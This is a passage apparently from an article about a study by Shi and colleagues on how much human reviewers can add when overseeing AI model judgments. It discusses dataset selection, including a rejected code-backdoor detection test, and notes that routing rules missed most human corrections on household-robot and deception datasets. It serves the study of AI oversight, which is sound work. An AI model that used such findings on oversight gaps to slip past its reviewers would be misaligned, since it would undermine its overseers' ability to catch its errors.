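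The choice of datasets also widened the gap. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected a test for hidden backdoors in code, for example, because the model scored 95.8% on it. When a model is right that often, people can correct at most a few per cent of its answers. The study therefore covers only oversight tasks that models found hard in 2026, and the gap may be much smaller in everyday rating work.

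A gain of a few points seems more achievable than 12, and most of it depends on detecting the model's confident mistakes. The failures were also concentrated on the tasks that matter most for safety. The higher-confidence rule and the two language-model routers all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections on the household-robot tasks and the two deception datasets, but only 3% to 4% on the other five datasets.
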